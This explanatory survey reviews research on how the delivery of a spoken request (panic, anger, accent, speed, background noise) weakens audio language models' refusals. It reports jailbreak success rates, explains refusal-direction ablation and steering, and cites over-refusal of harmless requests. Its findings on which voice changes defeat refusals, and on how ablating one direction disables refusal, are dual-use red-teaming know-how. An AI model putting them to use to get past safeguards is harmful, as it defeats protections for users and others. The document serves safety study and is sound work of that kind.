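# Why changes in how a request is spoken can defeat an AI model's refusals

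## How does a speech model turn sound into a refusal?

An audio language model is an AI system that responds to speech directly, without first converting it to a written transcript. Companies build voice assistants on these models and train them, like text chatbots, to refuse requests for harmful help. Some of these refusals depend on the request's delivery, which here means the accent, emotion, speed, pitch and loudness of the voice, and any background noise.

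*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the question "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" as a mild example of a request that safety-trained models decline. A voice assistant might decline to answer it when asked in a level tone, then list the tools when the same person repeats the question word for word in a panicked voice. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) reports this pattern with synthetic speech. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave harmful answers to 4 of 95 requests in a neutral voice and to 38 of the same 95 in a panicked one.

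Misrecognized words probably account for little of this gap. Qian and Li excluded requests whose recordings had a word error rate of 5% or more, though they acknowledge that smaller recognition differences may remain. That leaves the question of why a refusal disappears when the model still has the words that triggered it.

The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that change the wording, for instance by wrapping a request in a story, from attacks that change the speaker's voice or process the recording. Only a matched-text comparison, which keeps the words fixed and changes the delivery, can help explain why the way a request is spoken affects refusals. Much of the work on attacks against audio models does not make this comparison, but *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker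 Emotional Variations* (2025) does, using the same requests as text, in neutral speech and in five emotional voices.

### From sound wave to answer

Older voice assistants ran three systems in sequence. A speech recogniser transcribed the request, a text language model answered it, and a synthesiser read the answer aloud. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, an OpenAI engineering post, Uberti and Malkani (2026) fault this design for ignoring tone and pacing. The same limitation protects refusals from changes in delivery. If a calm recording and a panicked one produce the same transcript, the language model receives the same input, and only random sampling can make its answers differ. Delivery can affect the answer only by causing a transcription error.

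An audio language model has no such guarantee. In the basic design, a speech encoder turns the sound wave into a sequence of vectors, a projector converts those vectors into inputs that a language model can use, and the language model itself, the backbone, writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, write the whole chain as one probability. With $a$ for the audio, $\mathcal{E}$ for the encoder, $\mathcal{P}$ for the projector, $e_t$ for any accompanying text and $y_1,\dots,y_I$ for the tokens of the response:

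$$P(y_1,\dots,y_I \mid a,t)=\prod_{i=1}^{I} P\big(y_i \mid y_{<i},\ \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{E}(a)),\ e_t\big)$$

Delivery enters through $a$, and nothing in the formula forces two recordings of one sentence to give the same $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{E}(a))$.

Qwen2-Audio, for example, first converts a recording into a spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds (Chu, Xu and colleagues, *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, 2024). Its encoder, initialised from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, then turns the grid into roughly one vector per 40 milliseconds. At the neutral speaking rate in Qian and Li's test, 150 words a minute, the stop-sign question lasts 4.4 seconds and becomes about 110 vectors. At their fast rate, 235 words a minute, it becomes about 70. A change in speaking rate, even with no change in emotion, therefore gives the backbone a different sequence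 of a different length, whereas a typed question would give identical tokens every time.

The projector narrows this gap but doesn't close it. According to *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026), most current models use a simple linear projector, while some, such as SALMONN, use a small network that condenses the encoder's output. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) says this component turns low-level phonetic and acoustic information into something more text-like. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) found that a linear readout could still partly recover loudness and pitch from the last layer of Qwen2-Audio's backbone. The fit for loudness, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.92 at the first layer to 0.86 at the last, and the fit for pitch fell from 0.63 to 0.48.

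The same backbone also builds something close to a transcript. When Billa translated its internal states into vocabulary items, words from the spoken sentence appeared in the later layers, and erasing the directions that predict text reduced accuracy to zero on every task. Models of this kind seem to work mainly from an internal transcript, along with a little information about the voice. This makes it more puzzling that a change in delivery can defeat a refusal, since a model that relies so heavily on words might be expected to base its refusals on them too.

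Speech model designs have since changed. Researchers have made many of the internal measurements on Qwen2.5-Omni. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes its split into a "Thinker" that generates text and a "Talker" that voices it, so a refusal should be sought in the Thinker. For its successor, the Qwen Team trained a new encoder on 40 million hours of audio, cut the rate to one vector per 160 milliseconds, and mixed text with audio from the early stages of pretraining (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026). It is less accurate to describe such a system as a finished text model with sound added later, and findings from older models may not hold for it.

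### Refusal training and how far it reaches

A language model fresh from pretraining predicts text and has no settled habit of refusing. Developers add the habit afterwards. They fine-tune the model on example conversations in which a harmful request meets a refusal, and then usually train it on preferences between pairs of responses. Chu and colleagues used a common form of preference training, direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

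$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y_w$ the response that human annotators marked as good, $y_l$ the one they marked as bad, $P_\theta$ the model in training and $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the model in training comes to favour the good response over the bad one more strongly than the reference does. For a harmful $x$, the good response is a refusal. The average covers only inputs in the training set. If none of them is a request spoken in a panicked voice, the loss does not directly train the model's response to such requests, and whether it refuses a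 harmful one depends on how widely the change in the weights generalises.

In many audio models, developers did most of the refusal training on the text backbone before attaching an audio encoder. The refusals should still carry over to speech if the projector produces vectors that the backbone processes much as it would the written words. Meta aimed for this in its speech interface for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a system that responds to speech consistently with the text-only version. Refusals mostly do carry over when a request is plainly harmful and involves no attack. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports refusal rates above 91% for every open model in its test, with little loss from text to speech.

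Speech models don't always refuse harmful requests. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, dropped LLaMA-Omni because it refused almost nothing, and the five models they kept refused between 60% and 100% of harmful spoken requests. Whether speech leads to worse responses than text also depends on the model. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 gave more toxic responses to audio than to text, and Qwen2 did the reverse.

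Training a model to handle speech can weaken its refusals in at least two ways. Training the projector on transcription and question answering rewards the features those tasks need, but refusal may depend on different ones. If developers also fine-tune the backbone on audio tasks, they may disrupt the weights that produce refusals. DeSTA2.5, one of the models in Foo and Lee's test, keeps its backbone frozen, so it avoids the second problem.

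### Mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues described the general problem for text models in 2023. Pretraining covers a larger and more varied body of data than safety training does, so a model can follow requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. They called this mismatched generalisation. In their example, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in plain English but answered it when it was written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. They distinguished this from competing objectives, where a prompt brings the model's training to be helpful into conflict with its training to be safe, for example by dictating a cheerful opening that makes a refusal awkward.

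Spoken delivery looks like another case of this. A model pretrained on huge amounts of varied speech can follow panicked, accented or noisy English, but its refusal training may have included hardly any such speech. The analogy is a little loose, because Base64 is very unlike anything in a safety dataset, while a frightened voice is still speaking ordinary English. For the same explanation to cover both, refusals would have to be brittle enough to fail even on small departures from the training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes roughly that view, arguing that safety training uses relatively little data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it.

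The main explanations derive from mismatched generalisation, the idea that a model's refusals extend to fewer kinds of input than its abilities do. This describes an outcome but doesn't identify where in the network or the training data the gap arises. It also may not cover every case, since urgency in a voice might work more like a competing objective, by making help seem the right response.

### The refusal direction

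To look for the place where a refusal fails, researchers need a way to measure refusal inside the network. The standard tool comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 open text chat models. While a model processes an input, it holds a vector of numbers, an activation, at each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues recorded activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group, and subtracted. With $\mathbf{h}(x)$ for the activation on input $x$ at a chosen layer and position, $H$ for the harmful set and $B$ for the harmless one,

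$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{h}(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{h}(x),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}}=\frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}$$

The vector $\mathbf{r}$ is the refusal direction, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is that vector scaled to length 1. The projection $\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{h}(x)$ measures how far input $x$ lies along this direction. The researchers computed a candidate direction for every layer and every position just after the instruction, and kept the one that worked best on separate test prompts. Removing this one direction largely disabled refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made a model refuse a harmless request to list the health benefits of yoga.

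A made-up example in two dimensions shows how delivery could interfere (real activations have thousands). Suppose the average harmful activation is (5, 4) and the average harmless one is (1, 1). The difference is $\mathbf{r}=(4,3)$, which has length 5, so the unit vector is $\hat{\mathbf{r}}=(0.8,0.6)$. The harmful average projects to $0.8\times5+0.6\times4=6.4$ and the harmless average to 1.4. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever an activation's projection exceeds the midpoint, 3.9.

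| Input | Activation | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign question, calm voice | (4.5, 4) | 6.0 | refusal |
| Same words, panicked voice | (1.5, 4) | 3.6 | answer |
| Same words, calm voice, background noise | (2.7, 6.4) | 6.0 | refusal |

Panic and noise both move the activation exactly 3 units from the calm version. Panic moves it partly against the refusal direction, so the projection onto that direction drops below the threshold and the model stops refusing. Noise moves it at right angles to the refusal direction, which leaves the projection unchanged, so the model still refuses. A large shift in a model's activations is therefore not evidence of danger unless the direction of the shift is known.

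Real models may not have such a clean threshold, but Qian and Li report a similar pattern in Qwen2-Audio, with a projection of +0.42 for neutral speech and −0.31 for panicked speech. Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in text models and finds a distinct direction for each, although pushing along any of them changes behaviour in much the same way.

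### What a look inside the model can prove

Four methods supply nearly all the internal evidence on this question, and they support claims of different strength.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Foo and Lee could distinguish harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly using activations at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, yet removing that difference there barely changed the refusal margin, which measures how strongly the first output token favours a refusal opening over a compliant one. The effect was about a seventieth of the effect at layer 16. A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies harm, like a difference in phrasing between the harmful and harmless prompts.

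Ablation removes one component of an activation and checks whether behaviour changes:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

In the example, removing the component moves the calm question from (4.5, 4) to (−0.3, 0.4), where its projection is zero, and the model no longer refuses. A change in behaviour shows that the model depended on the component, provided that removing something arbitrary does less damage. In Billa's results, erasing pitch and loudness from Qwen2-Audio cut its accuracy at recognising emotion from 43.5% to 25.5%, but erasing a random (and much larger) set of directions cut it to 19.1%, so the first drop doesn't prove that the model uses the voice. A result of no change is also hard to interpret, because later layers may restore what an earlier one lost.

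Steering instead adds a vector. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ to the panicked question gives (5.5, 7), which projects to 8.6, and the refusal returns. If steering produces refusals, it proves that adding the vector is enough to cause them, but not that the model normally refuses that way. A failure shows only that the particular vector didn't work. Lin and colleagues found that steering vectors derived from harmful and harmless speech made two audio models less safe, while a vector derived from written refusals helped. Some other direction in the speech activations might still have worked.

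In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they might take the activation at one layer from the calm recording and insert it while the model processes the panicked one. If the refusal comes back, the difference in activations that affects refusal passes through that point, at least for those recordings. This is the most direct test of a change in delivery, but it is awkward to run on speech because recordings of different speeds produce sequences that don't line up. Patching also gives little evidence about whether other points would work as well. Qian and Li ranked 784 components of Qwen2-Audio and patched the top one, which led to fewer harmful answers, but they claim only that it is a candidate location.

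A refusal that slides from 6.0 to 3.6 is compatible with several accounts of the cause, and more than one may be true of the same model:

- Refusal training used mostly written requests and calm, clear speech, so the model never learned to refuse reliably in other voices.
- A change in the sound alters the speech encoder's output, and the shift carries through to the backbone in a direction that lowers refusal.
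- Speech of any kind engages the refusal mechanism more weakly than text does, so that spoken requests start close to the threshold and a small push takes them below it.
- The rival view is that the model treats tone as part of the request, and answers a panicked speaker because panic suggests an emergency.

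## How often does a change of delivery alone defeat a refusal?

In comparisons that keep the words the same, a change of delivery can raise the rate of harmful answers by more than 30 percentage points, leave it unchanged, or lower it. The outcome depends heavily on the model. Two research groups got almost opposite results for Qwen2-Audio, a widely studied model, so the effect of delivery on that model is still in dispute.

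Researchers score these tests in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer judged harmful, usually by another AI model. The non-refusal rate is the share that get an answer without a recognisable refusal phrase such as "I am sorry", whether or not the answer is harmful.

### Large swings in some models, almost none in others

In the largest comparison, *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) turned 4,700 harmful questions into speech with a Google synthesiser and made 20 edited versions of each recording, changing the volume, speed, intonation, pitch, background noise, accent or emotion. They then tested nine models once on each recording, but used only a sample for GPT-4o-Audio because of the cost. They counted an answer as harmful if it was longer than 50 words and Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, flagged it.

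On the 2,497 most explicit questions, the 13-billion-parameter version of SALMONN, an open model, gave harmful answers to 31% of the unedited recordings. Background noise raised that rate by 22 to 29 points, depending on the type of noise. The 7-billion-parameter version started from the same rate and rose by 7 to 20 points. Qwen2-Audio started at 16.8%, and 19 of the 20 edits lowered its rate, by between 1.6 and 7.7 points. GPT-4o-Audio changed very little. It gave harmful answers to 2 of 262 unedited recordings, and no edit added more than about four. In the other five models, no edit raised the rate by more than 8 points, and some lowered it by as much as 14.

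The same edit can have opposite effects on two sizes of one model. Faster speech raised the smaller SALMONN's attack success rate by 14 points and lowered the larger one's by 23. A stepped rise in intonation cut the smaller model's rate by 25 points or more. If unfamiliar sound simply weakened refusals, all of these rates should have risen. Some may have fallen because heavily edited recordings are hard to follow. A model that can't follow a recording gives a short or confused reply, which counts as a failed attack under the 50-word minimum. Cheng and colleagues tested the recordings without first discarding any that a model might mishear.

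Their judge, Llama Guard 3, is also a modest source of error. Three volunteers who marked the answers to 262 unedited recordings judged the rate of harmful answers to be up to 4.5 percentage points higher than Llama Guard 3 did. That gap is about as large as many of the effects of delivery on models other than SALMONN. Some of the error should cancel in comparisons between edited and unedited recordings, because the same judge scored the answers to both.

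Accent alone seems to matter little. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, tested five open models chosen for their high refusal rates. With an American voice, the models gave harmful answers to 2.0% of requests on average. Voices built for Australian, Singaporean, South African, Philippine, Kenyan and Nigerian English averaged 2.5%, and none went above 3.2%. In a small manual check, the judge (Llama Guard 3 again) wrongly flagged 1.6% of answers, so the half-point rise is too small to show that accent had an effect.

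Roh and colleagues found a much higher average rate, 11.4%, for what they call synthetic accents, which they made by having voices built for other languages read English text. The average ranged from 2.8% for a Chinese voice to 19.3% for a Japanese one. But a voice built for Japanese may garble English words as well as accent them, and the researchers give no transcription error rates for these recordings, so the result for natural accents is more informative.

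Tone has a small effect on plainly worded requests, at least in the two commercial models that *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested. An urgent voice raised the attack success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a set of 300 requests, that is about two more harmful answers from GPT-4o Realtime and four more from Gemini. The paper describes this as an increase of up to 30%, which is a relative figure.

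Yu and colleagues got larger effects when they wrapped the requests in a layered fictional story, a known way of defeating refusals, and then varied only the voice. GPT-4o Realtime's rate rose from 48% with a plain synthetic voice to between 54% and 58%, depending on the style. Gemini 2.0 Flash, already at 84%, gained less than 5 points. These results roughly fit the threshold picture of refusal, in which a small effect from the voice changes the outcome only for requests that the wording has already brought close to the threshold. Few blunt requests are that close. A check with human speakers found an effect in the same direction, but it used 20 story-framed requests, and the authoritative voice produced only two more harmful answers per model.

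### Most of the loss can come from speech itself

A spoken request differs from a typed one both in being speech and in how it is delivered, so comparing typed requests with emotional speech mixes the two effects. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* makes it possible to separate them because it also includes neutral speech. The researchers took 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and had a synthesiser speak them in imitation of acted clips at three levels of intensity, keeping the speaker the same. At least three listeners had to agree on the emotion and intensity of each emotional recording, and they also checked that it matched the written request.

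The table gives both scores, in percent, for seven of the ten models. The emotional score is for whichever of the five emotions had the highest rate.

| Model | Non-refusal: typed | Neutral speech | Highest emotion | Judged harmful: typed | Neutral speech | Highest emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN 7B | 19.8 | 82.7 | 91.3 (angry) | 23.7 | 34.2 | 32.2 (happy) |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.4 | 79.6 | 76.8 (happy) | 48.5 | 72.9 | 81.0 (disgusted) |
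| SpeechGPT | 8.9 | 34.6 | 30.8 (fearful) | 19.0 | 17.5 | 16.4 (sad) |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 23.7 (angry) | 1.2 | 3.3 | 8.0 (angry) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 (disgusted) | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.8 (disgusted) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.0 | 6.9 | 5.5 (fearful) | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 (sad) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 (fearful, happy) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 (sad) |

Moving from text to neutral speech removes most of SALMONN 7B's refusals, raising its non-refusal rate by 63 points, and anger adds fewer than 9 more. For MiniCPM-o, speech adds 4 points and anger adds more than 18. It is the only one of the ten models in which emotion adds much more than speech does. In three others, emotion adds slightly more, by less than 2 points. These figures slightly overstate emotion's effect, because picking the highest of five rates after the fact tends to produce a rise even if emotion has no effect.

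Some of the effect depends on how strong the emotion is. MiniCPM-o gave harmful answers to 3.5% of mildly angry requests, 3.7% of moderately angry ones and 16.9% of very angry ones. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities* concludes that medium intensity is often the most dangerous, but it was the most dangerous for only five of the ten models, by margins of 0.2 to 3.3 points. MiniCPM-o's jump at high intensity was larger than any of those margins. That jump may not extend to other angry or agitated recordings, because a screaming voice lowered MiniCPM-o's rate by 8 points in Cheng and colleagues' test.

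The choice of score can reverse the result. Anger gave SALMONN 7B its highest non-refusal rate, meaning that it refused in recognisable words least often, but the judge (GPT-4o) found only 22.3% of the answers to angry requests harmful, compared with 34.2% for neutral speech. The harmful rate was lower for every emotion than for neutral speech. Many of the extra non-refusals to angry requests were presumably vague, off-topic or incoherent.

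Yu and colleagues also found that only 13% of their failed spoken attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni ended in refusals. In the rest, the model broke off early, repeated itself, or did both. A response can also contain a refusal phrase and still be harmful. SALMONN 13B gave harmful answers to 48.5% of typed requests but avoided refusal phrases in only 30.4%, so it must sometimes have apologised and then helped, unless the judge was wrong. The non-refusal rate is more relevant to why refusals fail, but a rise in it shows only that the model refused less often, and the model may not have understood the requests.

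### The conflict over Qwen2-Audio

Qian and Li found that harmful answers rose from 4 to 38 out of 95 with a panicked voice. In the emotion test, Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers never exceeded 3% for any emotion. Panic and fear might not be comparable, but both studies also used an angry voice, and the rate was 37% in Qian and Li's study and 1% in the emotion test.

| | *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities* | Qian and Li |
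|---|---|---|
| Requests | 520 from AdvBench | 95 from AdvBench and HarmBench |
| Voices | CosyVoice 2, imitating acted clips | Microsoft's Azure synthesiser, with preset styles |
| Check on delivery | Listeners agreed on the emotion | Acoustic measurements |
| Input | Speech plus a written instruction to respond to it | Speech only |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Two of three automatic judges, plus a minimum length |
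| Attempts per recording | One | One |
| Harmful, neutral voice | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Harmful, angry voice | 1.2% | 36.8% |
| Harmful, fearful or panicked voice | 1.5% | 40.0% |

The number of attempts can't explain the gap, because each of these rates comes from a single attempt. A difference in judges probably doesn't explain it either. In the emotion test, 97% of Qwen2-Audio's replies to angry requests contained a refusal phrase, and a different judge would be unlikely to find a third of those replies harmful. Qian and Li's scoring also looks fairly strict, because it required more than 50 tokens of harmful content beyond any refusal phrase. Their judges agreed well with human markers on a sample of 200 answers.

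Differences in the requests could explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. Both studies drew on AdvBench and found low rates of harmful answers in a neutral voice, but Qian and Li's smaller set may contain more requests that the model only just refuses. If so, those requests would not be confined to one subject. The share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of the six deliveries ranged from 4 of 14 for hate speech to 10 of 15 for self-harm, with 10 of 17 for illegal activities. Qian and Li note that the self-harm figure is consistent with a model treating distress as a sign of crisis. But each category had only about 15 requests, so a few different answers would change the order.

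That leaves the voices and the written instruction. The instruction puts text beside the speech, and a model whose developers trained its refusals on text might refuse more readily when text is present. Neither study tested this. No single acoustic property of the voices accounts for all of Qian and Li's results. Their panicked style was faster than their neutral one and had 2.4 times the variation in pitch, but their whispered style, which was slower than neutral and had less than half the pitch variation, still got harmful answers to 28 of 95 requests. Fast speech got 32, and a commanding style, which used a different speaker, got 29.

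The totals also suggest that the different deliveries defeated mostly the same requests. The five styles that shared one speaker, including neutral, got harmful answers to 40 different requests between them, and panic alone got 38. The other four styles therefore defeated at most two requests that panic did not, so panic defeated at least 33 of the 35 that anger did. Perhaps these 40 or so requests are close to the threshold for refusal, and almost any departure from a neutral voice gets them answered. Or the styled recordings may share some by-product of the synthesiser that the neutral ones lack.

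A pilot with human speakers gives some evidence that the effect isn't just an artefact of synthesised speech. Three people each recorded the same 20 requests, and the failure rates were similar to those seen with Qwen2-Audio. Harmful answers followed 25 of 60 recordings in coached panic and 19 of 60 in a commanding voice. However, Qian and Li report no neutral recordings by the same speakers, so the pilot doesn't show how much the delivery contributed. Each set of 60 recordings also covers only 20 different requests, so the sample is effectively smaller than 60.

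Other tests of Qwen2-Audio support the low figures. In Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, a scream lowered the model's rate by 3.7 points and laughter lowered it by 4.4, while faster speech raised it by only 1.1. In Roh and colleagues' test, the rate was 1.4% with a filter that imitates whispering and 1.9% with the unedited voice. These edits differ from Qian and Li's styles, so they don't refute the result, but they make it hard to treat 40% as typical of the model. Other researchers can recheck the emotion test, whose recordings are public, but not Qian and Li's result, because Qian and Li have withheld their recordings and code to prevent misuse. For now, the jump from 4 to 38 is best read as a finding about one set of recordings.

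Absolute rates of harmful answers don't transfer well between studies, so only differences measured within one study are of much use for judging the effect of delivery. In neutral or unedited speech, SALMONN gave harmful answers to about 5% to 7% of requests in Qian and Li's controls, 31% in Jailbreak-AudioBench and 34% in the emotion test (the last two for the 7B version).

### What repeated attempts add

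Some of the most striking figures count a request as defeated if any one of several recordings succeeds. This raises the rate even when delivery has no effect. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

At $p=4/95$, the neutral rate in Qian and Li's test, at least one of six independent attempts would succeed about 23% of the time. Chance alone could produce no more than this at the same average rate, because attempts on the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If a model always picks its most probable next token, repeating an identical recording gives the same result every time.

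This affects one of Qian and Li's main comparisons. They report harmful answers to 44 of 95 requests when the wording was neutral and the voice emotional, and to 11 of 95 when the wording was emotional and the voice flat. The 44 includes every request that got a harmful answer in any of six deliveries, and they don't say whether the emotional wording also had six attempts. Their conclusion probably still holds, because a single panicked recording per request drew harmful answers to 38. Combining emotional wording with emotional audio raised the total only slightly, from 44 to 48.

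The same correction is more damaging to their results for commercial models. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 15 of 95 requests (16%) in at least one of the six deliveries, compared with 2.1% for one neutral recording. Six independent attempts at 2.1% would already give 12%. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 21%, and the same calculation gives 13% to 19% by chance, depending on which control sets the starting rate. Delivery may well have contributed, but these totals can't show that without a control that also gives neutral speech six attempts.

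Pooling attempts can also make a model look fragile even when changes in delivery lower its average rate of harmful answers. When Cheng and colleagues tried 32 combinations of edits on each of 262 requests, Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from 13.3% to 48.8%, though almost every edit had lowered it in the single-edit test. SALMONN 7B went from 31.6% to 85.1%, and GPT-4o-Audio from 0.7% to 8.4%. Suppose an edit makes a model refuse eight requests it used to answer and answer three it used to refuse. The number of harmful answers falls by five, but the pooled count rises by three because it still includes the original eight. The pooled rate measures how unstable the refusals are, while the average over single attempts measures whether a particular delivery weakens them, so an explanation might account for one and not the other.

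### Misheard requests

A refusal can also disappear because the model misheard the request, which would be a failure of speech recognition. Researchers usually screen for this with the word error rate. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and the transcript is compared with the intended words:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words replaced, $D$ the number dropped, $I$ the number inserted, and $N$ the number of words in the original. The stop-sign question has 11 words, so one mistake gives a rate of 9%. Qian and Li's 5% limit required a perfect transcript for any request of up to 20 words.

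Without such a filter, recognition and refusal are hard to tell apart. Roh and colleagues report some of the largest effects of any sound edit, with rises of more than 50 points for particular models and accents under reverberation. They also measured how well Whisper, the recogniser on which all five of their models draw, could transcribe the edited speech. For American English, averaged over the five models, the figures line up closely:

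| Edit | Word error rate | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper effect | 9% | 2.2% |
| Echo | 9% | 2.5% |
| Reverberation (guitar) | 16% | 17.6% |
| Reverberation (room) | 38% | 27.7% |
| Reverberation (railway) | 48% | 28.4% |

The unedited recordings got harmful answers 2.0% of the time, so the two edits that left the words mostly intact barely changed the rate. This doesn't prove that mishearing caused the other edits' effects, because strong reverberation could garble the words and separately disturb whatever produces refusals. It is also a little odd that a model missing half the words gives more harmful answers. Roh and colleagues suggest that transcription errors let harmful cues get past the safeguards, which would happen if the model lost the alarming word but kept the subject. Either way, these results can't count as cases where the model understood the request and failed to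 refuse it.

A filter still leaves some doubt because it treats all words alike, although a refusal may depend on one or two of them. If a recogniser transcribes "a stop sign" as "a tall pine", only two words are wrong, an error rate of 18%, but the request has become harmless. The recogniser is also usually separate from the model being tested, so a clean transcript shows that the words were recoverable from the sound, but not that the model recovered them. Checks by human listeners, as in the emotion test, have the same limitation. A stricter check would have the tested model repeat the request in the same session. Misrecognition is still not a likely explanation for all the effects. MiniCPM-o's response to anger, for example, came from recordings that several listeners had checked against the text.

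### Newer models

The commercial models in these tests of harmful requests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, date from 2024 or early 2025. Evidence on more recent systems comes mainly from open models. Feng and colleagues tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench set, first with one plain recording of each request and then with 20 versions of it, 19 of which had altered sound. All versions used the same English wording. The researchers allowed a word error rate of up to 25%, but the average in a trial batch was 2%.

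| Model | Harmful answers, one plain recording | Harmful answers, any of 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 1% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 3% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2% | 13% |
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 40% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 62% |

Across all ten models, the average success rate rose from 7% to 22%. These are pooled rates, but chance affects them less than most pooled rates because the models always chose the most probable next token. An unchanged recording should therefore get the same answer every time, so the extra successes must come almost entirely from the change in sound. For about 40 of the 100 requests, some alteration of the sound got Audio Flamingo 3 to answer something it had refused. These rates don't measure how often an alteration made a model refuse something it had answered.

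Feng and colleagues report a higher average, 46%, for versions that varied the speaker's accent, emotion, age, sex and speed. They also translated many of the requests into other languages, so the wording often changed along with the delivery. Qwen3-Omni went from 0% to 24% on these versions, but only to 1% when the English words stayed the same.

Delivery also affects refusals of harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures how often models wrongly refuse requests that sound harmful but aren't. With the words and background held fixed, Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of requests in a neutral voice, 45.5% in a fearful one and 44.5% in a happy one. Switching from a male to a female voice lowered its refusal rate by 8 percentage points. Emotion slightly raised Gemini 2.5's refusal rate, from 65.8% for neutral speech to 67.3% for fearful and 68.5% for happy speech. Faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse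 more of these requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refuse fewer.

Qwen3-Omni refuses nearly every openly harmful request however the recording sounds. But the voice does affect its response to requests it could either refuse or answer, such as the harmless ones in *AOR-Bench*, about half of which it refuses. A test using only openly harmful requests could miss this effect.

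## Is the refusal training data too narrow?

These failures may occur because developers trained the models to refuse typed requests, or requests in a few clean voices, and the refusals don't extend much further. Qian and Li suggest that their own results may arise because safety training includes too little emotionally intense speech. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* calls for training data that makes models robust to changes of emotion. Neither study tested this explanation. Training experiments show that about a thousand spoken examples can sharply change how often a model refuses plain speech, but those experiments didn't vary accent, emotion or speed. Developers also disclose little about their safety data, so claims that a particular model learned from too few voices are usually inferred from its behaviour.

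### Two versions of the explanation

The refusal training data may be too narrow in either of two ways, which predict different results. The model may have been trained on no examples of refusing spoken requests, in which case every refusal of a spoken request depends on what it learned from text. Or it may have been trained on such examples, but only with requests in clean synthetic voices.

| Input | Refusal training on text only | Refusal training on text and clean synthetic speech |
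|---|---|---|
| Calm synthetic speech | Weaker refusals than for text, unless the backbone processes speech much as it does text | About as reliable as text |
| Emotional or edited speech | Weaker than calm speech only if the change moves the input further from its written equivalent | Weaker the less it resembles the training voices |
| Calm human recordings | About the same as calm synthetic speech | Weaker than calm synthetic speech |

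The last row differs because speech encoders learn largely from recordings of people. A synthetic voice should have no advantage over a human one unless the refusal training used synthetic voices.

Different models in the emotion test fit different versions of this explanation. SALMONN 7B lost most of its refusals when requests moved from text to a neutral voice, as the text-only version predicts. MiniCPM-o lost few until the voice was angry, which fits the clean-voice version better. Different companies built these models, so one version need not hold for all of them.

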